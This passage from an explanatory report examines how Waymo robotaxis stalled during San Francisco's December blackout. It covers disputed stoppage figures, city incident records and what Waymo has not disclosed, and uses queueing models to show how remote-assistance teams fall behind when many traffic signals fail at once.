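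| At least 63 manual retrievals | City | Times a person had to come and move a Waymo car |
| 42 incidents | City | Separate reports of robotaxi trouble at a known location, 2 pm to midnight |
| 31 hotline calls | City | Calls from 911 dispatchers to Waymo's first responder line, about 3 to 8 pm |

The 1,593 figure counts stops, so a car that stalled at three intersections added three to the total. Only 829 Waymo robotaxis were in the area, which gives an average of about 1.9 stops per car, but the number of cars that stalled at all is unknown. If each affected car stopped four times, for example, about 400 cars would account for all the stops. The most common mistake is to read the figure as the number of cars that stalled. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote in a summary of a later hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, which is more than were in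 the area.

The summary also said that the cars had stalled "at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes". Waymo told the Commission that some of the stops had nothing to do with a dark signal, though many people have taken the total as a count of cars stopped by dead traffic lights. It gave other possible causes, including erratic driving by other people, a congested merge, and waiting behind another stationary vehicle. If one robotaxi waits three minutes for an agent to answer and a second is stuck behind it, both might log a stoppage event, though only the first has sent a confirmation request.

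Strictly, the second car shouldn't count, because it needs only a clear road, not outside assistance. But Waymo says it can't always tell whether assistance was necessary unless an expert reviews the stop. The total may therefore overstate how many cars needed help. It also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes, so a car that waited 110 seconds at a dark signal would not be counted, even if its lane missed eleven turns.

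Waymo concluded that the total does not indicate its effect on traffic. That is fair, but a count of the stops made while a request was unanswered would be a much better measure. Waymo presumably knows which stops those were, but it has not released a count.

As a rough lower limit, 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings involved no two-minute stop, since more than that many would remain even if each of the 1,593 stops came just before a different crossing. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because some of the stops happened elsewhere and one crossing could involve several. The stops could do a lot of damage to traffic even if most crossings were smooth, particularly if many of them came in the same few hours of the evening.

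The 96% figure covers how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that blocked a lane for half an hour and then drove off counts as a success, as does one that moved after two minutes and five seconds. SFMTA assumed the other 4% were the long blockages people had filmed. Some probably were, but Waymo also retrieved cars that had parked out of the way of traffic, and some of the worst blockages may have ended with the car driving off.

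Waymo and SFMTA also disagree about how often first responders had to move the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases. SFMTA found at least four in its records and thought the true number was higher, since crews may not stop to record such incidents during an emergency.

Early estimates of Waymo's San Francisco fleet varied. Common Dreams put it at around 300 cars, while Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell estimated 800 to 1,000, which fits Waymo's later figure much better. Waymo had just over 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so about a third of its cars were in the blackout for part of the day.

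### What the city recorded

SFMTA searched the city's records for reports of robotaxi trouble and found 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted multiple calls about the same incident once and left out complaints that did not give a location. People reported most of the incidents by calling 311. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one robotaxi, and reports of a fifth mentioned emergency services.

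The city's total is far smaller than Waymo's because it includes only incidents that someone reported. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who lives in San Francisco, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers would go around one stalled Waymo car, but that people would call 311 once a few had stacked up. If he is right, the reports cover the worst blockages reasonably well but miss most of the others.

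Immobilized Waymo cars blocked the city's Muni buses and trains in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. One 311 caller complained of waiting almost 15 minutes to cross an intersection because a Waymo car was blocking the bus. Staff at the agency's control centre said transit operators had reported more cases by voice, but nobody wrote them down.

The 31 calls to Waymo's hotline took two hours and 36 minutes in total. The city could not document exactly how much of that time dispatchers spent on hold, but estimated that it was a large majority. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes.

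Dispatchers had little time to spare. They received 3,978 calls to 911 that day, about 40% more than average, and the fire department had 58% more calls for service than usual over 24 hours. People were trapped in lifts, and the power loss had set off building alarms. SFMTA said the large majority of the 911 calls did not involve robotaxis.

The agency was generally cautious about assigning blame. It wrote that its records, which the city keeps to run its services, "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how robotaxis affected the emergency response. It is also hard to separate the harm done by stranded cars from the harm done by the blackout itself, since buses stuck in gridlock would have been late even without Waymo cars in front of them.

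This caution applies most to the comparison of 42 incidents with six. Traffic was much worse than on the previous Saturday, and people who had seen the videos may have been more likely to report a stalled robotaxi. The three incidents involving the fire department are stronger evidence, because dispatchers logged the place, time and obstruction as each incident happened. But the filing doesn't show how much of the ambulance's 40-minute delay was due to the car rather than the traffic around it.

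### Does a backlog explain it?

Waymo's explanation changed over the first three days. On Sunday, the company said some cars had stayed still longer than usual to confirm the state of an intersection. On Monday, a spokesperson said the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some of the confirmations. In a blog post on Tuesday, Waymo blamed a spike in requests and the backlog it created. The company did not mention connectivity in that post or in its January answer to the Commission.

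The two explanations call for different remedies. Hiring more agents could ease a shortage, but it would not help much if the cars needed a better network to reach them. Both problems may have occurred at once, since a poor connection makes each request take longer and so adds to the backlog. Engineers who spoke to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell suspected that the mobile network had failed. Most of the stopped cars later drove on by themselves. This suggests that few lost their connection permanently, but it doesn't rule out slow or patchy service.

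Stanford CIS also raised the possibility that the agents sent advice the cars did not accept, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting requests and assigning them to agents. In either case, there would have been a backlog, but not only because of a shortage of agents.

The timing of events that evening fits some kind of backlog well. Waymo dates the surge to about 5 pm, the ambulance and the second fire crew encountered stopped cars soon afterwards, and the city's reports peaked within three hours.

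The afternoon is harder to explain. A Waymo car was in the way at the substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the reported surge. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the Department of Emergency Management, later said the city began having trouble with the robotaxis "almost immediately", but Waymo said its cars had no notable problems in the first hours.

Both statements could be true. A handful of stalled cars would barely affect the statistics for a fleet of several hundred, but one is enough to hold up a fire crew. The city also recorded six robotaxi incidents on the previous Saturday, when there was no blackout, so a few of the early ones on 20 December may have been unrelated to the outage. The car at the substation, for example, might have stopped because of smoke or emergency vehicles. The city's filing doesn't give a reason or mention whether the signal there was dark.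 A backlog that began at 5 pm could not have caused that incident, though, so the backlog alone can't explain the whole day.

According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed slow answers on its first responder hotline to the same surge in requests. The surge may have made the hotline worse in December, but the hotline had already failed without one on 8 June 2025. City dispatchers made five calls to it that day, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

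Waymo described the blackout as a "unique challenge". Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying "This is not an edge case" and that California loses power all the time. Waymo's checks had worked during smaller outages, so the scale may well have been new to the company, but a large power cut was easy to foresee in a city known for earthquakes.

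William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo. He argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them cross without the extra confirmation. He may be right about the jams, but he assumes the cars would have crossed safely.

### The supervisors' hearing

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, repeated the account that requests had surged and responses had been slow, and blamed PG&E's forecasts for the timing of the suspension.

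Sam Cooper, manager of Waymo's incident response programme, said that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". He called its delay in setting up clear communication with the city unacceptable. He defended the decision to keep going for a while, saying that Waymo's protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely. According to SFCTA's summary, the company also apologized for the disruption.

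In the statement, Cooper accepted responsibility for poor communication, but not for the stopped cars. Waymo had told the Commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in the Commission's review of the rules. City officials were more concerned about who had to deal with the cars. Carroll said that her staff and other responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo, and the company agreed that it relied on them too much.

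Deputy Chief Pat Rabbitt of the fire department said that a Waymo car encroached on a scene where his crew was already working, inside an area that the city had told robotaxis to avoid, and that a firefighter had to deal with it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Slow answers to confirmation requests might explain why a car failed to leave such an area, but not why this one entered after the warning, if it did.

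### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage figures were confidential. It released the totals in January but kept its claim over the detailed data, so the city cannot see the more detailed reports that the company sends to the Commission. Waymo has still not made public:

- how many confirmation requests its cars sent, in total or by the hour
- how long the cars waited for answers
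- how long each stop lasted, and how many of the stops blocked a traffic lane
- where the cars stopped
- how many agents were on duty that evening

The judge asked Waymo how long the stoppages went on before anyone took corrective action. The company gave the number of stops and how they ended, but not how long they lasted. The judge also asked whether there were passengers in the stopped cars. Waymo described in general how riders can get out of a car, but did not say how many were on board that night.

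In March, company representatives also would not tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many vehicles there were for each remote agent. They gave the February figure of about 70 remote assistants, but staffing could have been different on a Saturday evening in December.

Journalists have since used public records to add some detail. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a June 2026 CNN investigation into robotaxis' effects on emergency responders, pedestrians and cyclists. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) cites data that Fast Company obtained from San Francisco's traffic management centre as evidence that robotaxis drain the city's resources.

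In late 2026, Fast Company reviewed hundreds of pages of records from agencies in San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, the records show six Waymo cars in one blocked intersection at Fisherman's Wharf during the blackout and another seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. This is consistent with the city's finding that a quarter of the reported incidents involved several robotaxis. The summary otherwise repeats the known totals for the day and does not include waiting times or the number of requests.

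The missing figures are in Waymo's own logs, and a records request to a city yields only what the city recorded. In November 2026, Hatlestad (2026) complained in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the company was still redacting how long stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the kerb. Hatlestad writes as a campaigner for public transit, but SFMTA had made the same complaint in February.

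The closest thing to a published duration is Cummings's estimate, also in GSMinfo's summary, that a robotaxi incident takes about 20 minutes to resolve on average. She seems to have meant the incidents that San Francisco's staff record during their ordinary work. Staff are more likely to record a long blockage than a short one, so 20 minutes is probably too high for a typical stop on 20 December.

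## Why do remote teams fall behind when many signals fail at once?

A remote team falls behind when requests arrive faster than its agents can answer them. Companies staff these teams for ordinary days, when cars run into trouble one at a time and for unrelated reasons. A blackout is a common-cause failure, meaning that many cars run into trouble for the same reason. Hundreds may need help at once, but the number of agents stays the same. Queueing theory, which call centres use to plan staffing, shows how quickly a team's spare capacity can run out.

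### Load, utilisation and waiting

Whether a team keeps up depends on the arrival rate (the number of requests per minute), the handling time and the number of agents. Multiplying the arrival rate by the handling time gives the load, the average number of agents busy at any moment. If ten requests arrive each minute and each takes two minutes, the load is 20 agents. Utilisation is the load divided by the number of agents on duty, so a team of 25 would be busy 80% of the time.

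Low utilisation doesn't guarantee a quick answer. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates that one person looking after ten robots that are learning manual tasks would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. These averages don't limit how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula. For a load of A and a team of c agents, the probability that a new request finds every agent busy is

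P = X / (S + X)

where X = (A^c / c!) × c / (c − A), and S = 1 + A + A^2/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)!. The average wait is then P × h / (c − A), where h is the handling time.

The term c − A is the average number of spare agents. Because it is in the denominator, the wait rises steeply as spare capacity runs out. In an invented team of 20 agents who spend one minute on each request, the average wait is about 17 seconds at 90% utilisation, 45 seconds at 95% and almost five minutes at 99%. A manager who watched only the waiting times would see little sign of trouble until the team was nearly out of spare agents. Once the load reaches 20, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows for as long as requests keep coming at that rate.

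Under Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, the average number of items in a stable system equals the arrival rate times the average time each item spends there. If ten cars stop every minute and each stays stopped for three minutes, about 30 cars are stopped at any moment. The law holds no matter what order the agents work in or how irregular the arrivals are.

### Why one team can look after hundreds of cars

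Sharing agents across a fleet (pooling) reduces the number of agents needed because few cars usually need help at the same moment. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 120 minutes of driving, and each request takes one minute. On average, about 7 agents are busy, and the number usually stays within a few of that. With 20 agents on duty, only about two requests in 100,000 would have to wait.

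Suppose the same 20 agents were split into ten pairs, each serving 80 of the cars. The workload per agent would be the same, but about one request in six would have to wait, because a busy pair couldn't get help from a quieter one.

Remote driving can benefit from pooling too. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled a fleet in which 125 remote drivers replaced 250 truck drivers. Each remote driver could take over another truck in the gaps between trips. The fleet needed fewer remote drivers when longer service hours spread the trips out.

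These savings depend on requests being independent, meaning one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. In a blackout, the same dead signals affect every car in the area. The 13 spare agents in the example can absorb chance fluctuations around an average of 7, but not a large rise in that average.

Pooling still helps somewhat if the outage is local. Waymo's agents serve all its cities, so agents who would otherwise have been idle or helping cars in Phoenix could help cars in San Francisco. But cars in Phoenix might then have to wait behind San Francisco's backlog, unless the company reserves some agents for them. About a third of Waymo's cars, a large share of those the pool serves, were in the blackout for part of the day.

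### A worked example with 800 cars

The example in this part uses a fleet close in size to Waymo's in the Bay Area, which Jacobs put at more than 800 cars in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The other numbers are invented.

The fleet still has 800 cars and 20 agents, and each request still takes one minute to handle, but an outage now makes each car send a request once every 10 minutes of driving instead of once every 120. If all the cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute, and the agents can answer only 20.

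The backlog can't grow without limit, because a fleet is finite and a car waiting for an answer doesn't send requests about other junctions. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send requests, and the arrival rate falls until it matches what the agents can handle. Engineers have long used a "machine-repair model" for this kind of problem, in which a few mechanics look after many machines and a broken machine can't break again until someone fixes it.

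Let N be the number of cars, c the number of agents, h the handling time and T the average driving time between requests. If M cars are moving, they send M/T requests a minute. A fully busy team answers c/h requests a minute. In the steady state these are equal, so

M = c × T / h = 20 × 10 / 1 = 200

About 200 cars are moving and the other 600 are stopped. Little's law then gives the average time that each request takes to clear:

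W = (N − M) / (c / h) = 600 / 20 = 30 minutes

The agent's own work takes only one of those minutes. Substituting for M gives W = N × h / c − T, which makes it easy to try other numbers.

| Driving time between requests (illustrative) | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time for a request to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 793 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 60 minutes | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
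| 20 minutes | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 700 | 35 minutes |

Doubling the usual rate of requests makes almost no difference because there are enough spare agents, but doubling it again stops a quarter of the fleet. The remote team starts to fall behind when cars send requests more often than about once every 39 minutes. A company that had coped well with a few small outages, as Waymo had, could therefore be much closer to this point than it would expect from that experience.

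The team also falls behind quickly. If the whole fleet enters the outage at once, half the cars are stopped after about 11 minutes, and only about 230 are still moving after half an hour. If the power returned at that point and each car went back to sending one request every 120 minutes, the agents would need almost 40 minutes to clear the backlog. Real cars might recover faster, since a car that detects its traffic light working again could move off without an answer.

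This team would need about 73 agents to avoid a lasting backlog, but only about 7 are busy on a normal day. Paying the other 66 to sit idle for most of the year would undo much of the saving that made remote assistance attractive.

#### How far to trust the example

Assuming that requests arrive evenly rather than in clumps matters little, and less than other simplifications, because the steady state depends only on averages as long as the agents stay busy throughout.

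In the model, a car moves only after an agent answers, although Waymo's cars often resolve a request themselves. If waiting cars resolved their own requests after 20 minutes on average, about 390 cars would be moving instead of 200, and the average stop would last about 10 minutes. The model also assumes that the whole fleet is inside the outage area, every car stays in service and any agent can answer any request. Suspending the service or sending people to retrieve stopped cars would leave fewer cars needing help.

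The example is also far worse than the outage Waymo reported. In the example's steady state, 1,200 cars an hour would stop for about 30 minutes each. Waymo's 1,593 stops of two minutes or more were spread over 11 hours, and not all of them involved a dark signal. So if San Francisco's team was saturated, the shortfall must have been smaller than in the example or lasted for a much shorter time.

### Could San Francisco's requests have overwhelmed 70 agents?

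Waymo said at the supervisors' hearing that its system had been overwhelmed, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The reason isn't obvious from the published figures, which are more than 7,000 dark-signal crossings that day and about 70 agents on duty at a time.

Suppose that every crossing produced exactly one request, that the crossings were spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon to 11 pm, and that all 70 agents were free to help. The agents would receive 10.6 requests a minute, and they would all be busy the whole time only if each request took about 6.6 minutes. Waymo says an ordinary request takes only seconds.

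Requests surged at about 5 pm. If half of the crossings had happened within a single hour, requests taking 72 seconds each would have kept all 70 agents busy for that hour. That duration is more plausible for an agent facing a dark, crowded junction, but it is still long by the company's usual standard. At 15 seconds per request, 70 agents could answer 16,800 requests in an hour.

| Requests (assumed) | Period | Agents free to help | Handling time that saturates them |
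|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 11 hours | 70 | 6.6 minutes |
| 3,500 | 1 hour | 70 | 72 seconds |
| 3,500 | 1 hour | 35 | 36 seconds |
| 7,000 | 1 hour | 35 | 18 seconds |
| 350 | 1 hour | 35 | 6 minutes |

The last row matters because Waymo said its cars asked for confirmation only in some cases. If one crossing in ten led to a request, even a very busy hour might have brought only 350 requests. At that rate, a backlog would form only if agents answered very slowly or very few were available.

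The outage must therefore have differed from the simple picture of one request per crossing, spread over the day and answered at the normal speed. Requests may have peaked much more sharply than the daily total suggests. Cars may have sent several requests at the same junction, for example because the ADS rejected the first answer or because the scene changed before the ADS could act on it. Agents may have taken longer to handle each request, or far fewer than 70 may have been available, because cars in other cities still needed help and not every agent is certified for every kind of request.

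The number of crossings is also a poor measure of the number of requests. It includes only cars that got across, so it would miss a request from a car that waited for an answer until someone drove it away. As the backlog grew, fewer cars would have crossed. Cars may also have sent requests about blocked lanes and police officers.

Little's law shows how much the missing durations matter. If the 1,593 recorded stops were spread evenly over 11 hours and each lasted the minimum of two minutes, about 5 cars would have been stopped at any moment. If all of them fell within three hours and lasted 20 minutes on average, the figure would have been about 177. Both calculations are illustrative and fit the published total, but 5 stopped cars would be a nuisance, while 177 would be a large obstruction. Waymo could resolve the uncertainty by publishing when each stop began and ended.

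### Bursts and batches

Researchers had considered requests for help arriving close together well before the blackout. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (*Beyond safety drivers*, 2020) estimated how many remote drivers the largest US metropolitan areas would need at peak times. They assumed that driverless cars made up 10% of vehicles, that each needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that a person spent ten minutes on each case.

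New York would need 103 remote drivers if requests arrived independently and 122 if they came in large bursts, an increase of 18%. In Phoenix, where there is less driving, the number would rise from 43 to 54, or 26%. Bursts are harder on a small team because it has fewer spare people.

These increases are small, but they cover only fluctuations in ordinary demand. In the worked example, the outage multiplies the rate of requests by 12. Hampshire and colleagues also modelled a system that turns requests away at once when everyone on the remote team is busy. This fits a phone line that gives callers an engaged tone, but a car stopped at a dark signal stays in the road and still needs an answer.

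Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied requests that arrive in batches. In the design they considered, a car that predicts trouble simulates many possible versions of the next few seconds and sends each one to a different person, so one difficult scene could create hundreds of requests at once.

One study found that the number of staff needed grows more slowly than the number of difficult scenes because of pooling. In its estimates, Los Angeles has 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many staff. But doubling the number of jobs per batch doubles the number of people needed.

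Daw and colleagues showed that when jobs arrive in batches, staffing for the average number per minute as if they came one by one "will always lead to inadequate staffing". Suppose, for illustration, that handling a job takes one minute on average and ten jobs arrive each minute. Under their formulas for a team with unlimited staff, an average of 10 people are busy whether the jobs arrive separately or in one batch of ten. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number busy typically strays from that average, is 3.2 people for separate arrivals and 7.4 for batches. A planner who allowed for three standard deviations above the average would want about 20 people for separate arrivals and 32 for batches.

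Requests in a blackout come from many cars over minutes or hours, so they aren't quite a batch in this sense. Daw and colleagues suggest that very rapid bursts may behave much like batches, but they left the question for later work. On ordinary days, a larger fleet needs fewer agents per car. In a citywide outage, however, twice as many cars in the city means roughly twice as many requests at once, so if such bursts do behave like batches, the number of agents needed would rise in proportion to the fleet. A robotaxi company that assigned more cars to each agent because quiet days allowed it would become more exposed to a blackout as it grew.

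### If every car needs a person at once

In the most extreme case, all the cars in a city need help at once. Goodall (2024) considered this case in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, a study of how governments might stop travel by interfering with automated vehicles.

Goodall had earlier used the Erlang C formula to estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumed that each request took five minutes and that a vehicle needed help once per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California handed control back to a human in 2018. On average, about 147,000 vehicles are moving in Boston at any moment. If they all needed a remote driver at once, the operators estimated for the whole country would be too few for Boston.

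On the same assumptions, Boston's 147,000 moving vehicles would keep about 31 operators busy on an ordinary day, because each vehicle needs a person for only five minutes in every 397 hours.

The comparison is fairest for remote driving, where an operator must stay with a car for the rest of its trip. Confirmation checks are much shorter. If all 19,072 operators were on shift and each request took five minutes, they could answer one request from every moving car in Boston in about 39 minutes. With a quarter of them on shift, it would take more than two and a half hours. So even a national team would leave many cars stopped for a long time, though it would eventually get through them if each car needed only one answer.

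Goodall notes that no jurisdiction requires one remote operator per vehicle. A company would have little reason to choose that ratio, since it would have to pay as many people as if every car had a driver.

### Can one agent help several cars at the same time?

Wolf and colleagues propose a control centre where each remote operator handles one vehicle at a time, while a separate fleet manager watches the fleet and decides which requests are most urgent. They cite earlier work which argued that one person can't do both jobs at once, because building up an understanding of a scene takes too much mental effort. Under this arrangement, a team of 70 could help at most 70 cars at once.

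In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide automated cars through road works in a simulator. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. They could control only one car at a time, though they could watch a second.

As the number of cars rose, participants missed more requests, left cars waiting longer and steered them further from the middle of the lane. On a 20-point scale, they rated their workload at 5.5 with one car and 9.5 with four. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate.

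Waits and workload also depended heavily on how the agent gave help. Participants either chose from paths that the car proposed, placed points on the road, or drew the whole path with a mouse. Choosing a path led to the shortest waits and the lowest workload, and drawing one was worst on both, especially with four cars. A confirmation check is most like choosing a proposed path, so an agent should be able to handle more requests than these participants did in the harder versions. But the car in the experiment always had at least one good path to offer, which may not be true at a junction full of stopped traffic.

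The participants were 24 years old on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week. They weren't tired, and the simulator had no network delay. Colley and colleagues describe their results as a best-case baseline. An agent in the third hour of a blackout would probably do worse.

A drone experiment suggests something similar. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators coped fairly well with three drones but found it harder with more than six, partly because the number of interactions between drones grew much faster than the number of drones. Robotaxis have few such interactions unless several are stuck at the same junction.

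An agent may still be able to look after more than three cars in total, since most cars need no help at any given moment. But when several need help at once, giving each agent more of them mostly means that requests wait on the agent's screen instead of in the company's list.

Long quiet periods may also cause problems. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that people with too little to do can become less vigilant, while extra information during a difficult case can overload them. It adds that the rules for assigning new requests while an agent is busy will affect the workload. A team that had been quiet all afternoon and then got hundreds of requests at 5 pm might have both problems in one shift.

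### How a backlog feeds itself

The worked example kept the handling time and the rate of requests fixed. In a real outage, the backlog could increase both.

Handling time may rise because each request comes from a scene the agent has never seen, and an old request takes longer to understand than a new one. After a request has waited 20 minutes, the vehicles around the car have probably changed, and the agent may have to work out whether the original question still applies. In the worked example, each agent covers 40 cars, so each extra second of handling adds 40 seconds to the average stop. If handling time rose from 60 to 90 seconds, the average stop would grow from 30 to 50 minutes.

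Stopped cars can also block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed to images from the blackout that showed some robotaxis blocking others. If an agent tells the third car in such a line that it may go, it still can't move until the first two do, and by then it may need another confirmation. If one in three answers were wasted this way, the effect in the worked example would be the same as raising the handling time to 90 seconds.

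Smith suggested that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars before others, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately. He also suspected that requests were poorly sorted, which could help explain why a team of 70 fell behind on a volume of requests that it might, in theory, have been able to answer.

Congestion may itself lead to new requests. A robotaxi that blocks a lane forces other drivers to go around it, and a second robotaxi may then meet traffic on the wrong side of the road or a blocked junction. It may need help there even if it could have handled the dark signal alone. A text that Waymo's Tekedra Mawakana sent the mayor that evening, published by Mass Transit, suggested that traffic was limiting the cars' options: "Given congestion pull over may be best at times." A car that pulls over properly no longer blocks the lane, but it first needs a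 free space at the kerb and a way to reach it.

This cycle may be able to start without a power cut. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, though that doesn't show that unanswered requests were to blame.

Congestion also prevents some requests, because cars in slow traffic reach fewer dark signals per hour. Whether it adds more requests than it prevents probably depends on the street. On a wide avenue where drivers can get past, a stopped robotaxi might cause few further requests, while on a narrow street it could hold up every robotaxi behind it, including some that already have an agent's permission to go.

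## What else can fail in the same emergency?

An emergency that overwhelms remote agents can also disrupt a robotaxi company's backups, such as its phone lines, its charging depots and the crews who collect stranded cars. This is a common-cause failure within the company's own operation, and it makes backups less useful than their individual failure rates suggest. Suppose a company has two backups, and each is out of action on 1% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both will be out on the same day about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each one's failures come from an event that hits both, such as a power cut, both will be out on the same day about once every two and a half years.

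The substation fire of 20 December disrupted several parts of Waymo's operation at once. It knocked out traffic signals and cut power to some of the company's own facilities. Waymo did not tell the Commission which ones, or whether cars could still charge there. The first responder hotline slowed down, and crews going out to collect cars faced the same gridlock. The remote agents were in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so they presumably had power throughout.

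The table shows what a company loses with each part and what should keep working.

| Part that fails | What the car or company loses | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Requests, camera feeds, advice and new instructions to the fleet | The ADS, which runs on the car's own computers |
| Remote centre or company servers | The agents' view of the cars, their advice and sometimes contact with riders | The ADS and field crews, though crews may not know where the cars are |
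| Depots and charging | A place to send cars and a way to recharge them | Cars on the road, until their charge runs low |
| First responder hotline | The quickest way for police and firefighters to get a car moved | Remote assistance, if separate staff handle it |
| Field crews | Removal of cars that can't drive away | Any car that can still drive itself |

In principle, an autonomous car can keep driving when every system outside it fails. Whether it does depends on how its company has programmed it to react, and some fleets have stopped.

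### Three reasons why a stopped car may not move

A driver stuck behind a robotaxi with its hazard lights on can't tell why it has stopped. The car may have a working link to the remote centre, but no agent is free to answer its request. It may have lost its link, so the request or the reply never arrives. Or an agent may have answered, but traffic, a crowd or floodwater still blocks the car's path.

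If a car is waiting for a free agent, more agents would help, as would software that asks for confirmation less often. More agents won't help a car that has no connection. It needs another way to connect, such as a second mobile carrier, or software that can finish the crossing or pull over without advice. If the road is blocked, someone has to clear it, and the company would have done better to keep the car out of the area.

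A company should be able to tell these cases apart from its logs. A long gap between a request reaching the centre and the agent's reply suggests a shortage of agents. If the delay comes before the request reaches the centre, the cause is probably the network, and if it comes after the car receives the reply, the cause is probably on the road. One car can also have several of these problems in turn. For example, traffic may close in around a car while it waits for an agent, so that the reply comes too late to be useful.

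All three problems may have been present in a traffic jam in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood, on Friday 11 August 2023. About ten cars stopped on two narrow streets, according to Fortune (2023). They belonged to Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed. Cruise first blamed the mobile network, and one of its managers told a city supervisor that the Outside Lands music festival had affected connections and remote advisers' ability to route cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. Police gave the same explanation, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023). But the festival was about four miles away, which seems far for its crowd to overload the network in North Beach.

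KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports that Cruise changed its account within days. The company now said that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped to wait for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians got in its way, other Cruise cars lined up behind it, and the cars took about 15 minutes to drive on. Cruise still said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars.

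SFist (2023) also reprinted a post from someone who had heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's "vehicle agents" were busy. This is weak evidence, and the agents could have been field staff rather than remote staff. If the post was accurate, Cruise had a blocked path, a slow network connection and too few available staff on the same evening, and a better network alone would not have cleared the street.

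### Did a loss of mobile coverage stop the cars in San Francisco?

Waymo at first blamed poor connectivity for some of the delays, and Axios reported that the December blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Coverage was probably poor in places, because cell sites need power and many have backup batteries that last only a few hours. If batteries ran out in the late afternoon, that would fit with the trouble starting at about 5 pm.

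Neither Waymo nor the city has published evidence that a lost connection stopped any particular car. Waymo also reported a surge in requests, which is evidence against a complete loss of coverage because fewer requests should have reached the agents in that case.

This argument isn't conclusive, because Waymo might have counted the requests afterwards from the cars' own logs, including some that never arrived. A weak signal could also have let short requests through while slowing the video that agents need to answer them, and that delay would have looked like a shortage of agents.

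Settling the question would require comparing the times and places of the stops with mobile carriers' records of which cell sites were down. Waymo keeps its detailed stoppage data confidential, and the Federal Communications Commission generally does the same with carriers' outage reports.

It is also unclear what a Waymo car does if it loses its link while waiting at a dark signal. According to a local news item quoted in Briefly's *Supervisor Mahmood Calls For Hearings Into Waymo After This Weekend's Mass-Stalling Shambles*, the cars can "allegedly" operate without a wireless signal. Waymo's filing describes cars that wait until agents address their requests. Unless the software times out, a car that loses its link after sending a request could wait for a reply that can't arrive. Waymo's assurance that its cars can stop safely without a connection is of little use here, since the car has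 already stopped, possibly in a traffic lane.

### When the company's own systems fail

A fault inside the company can also cut off a fleet from its staff. Cruise lost contact with all its cars for 20 minutes on the evening of 18 May 2022, according to internal documents described in Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*. While the cars were stopped in the street, staff could not see where they were, talk to the riders inside, or use the system for guiding stopped cars to the side of the road, so a larger remote team would not have helped.

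It happened again on 28 June, when nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a server and stopped over a 90-minute period, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) said as many as 20 stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton Streets for about two hours. Cruise recovered some cars through remote assistance and sent people to move others, according to S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* (2022).

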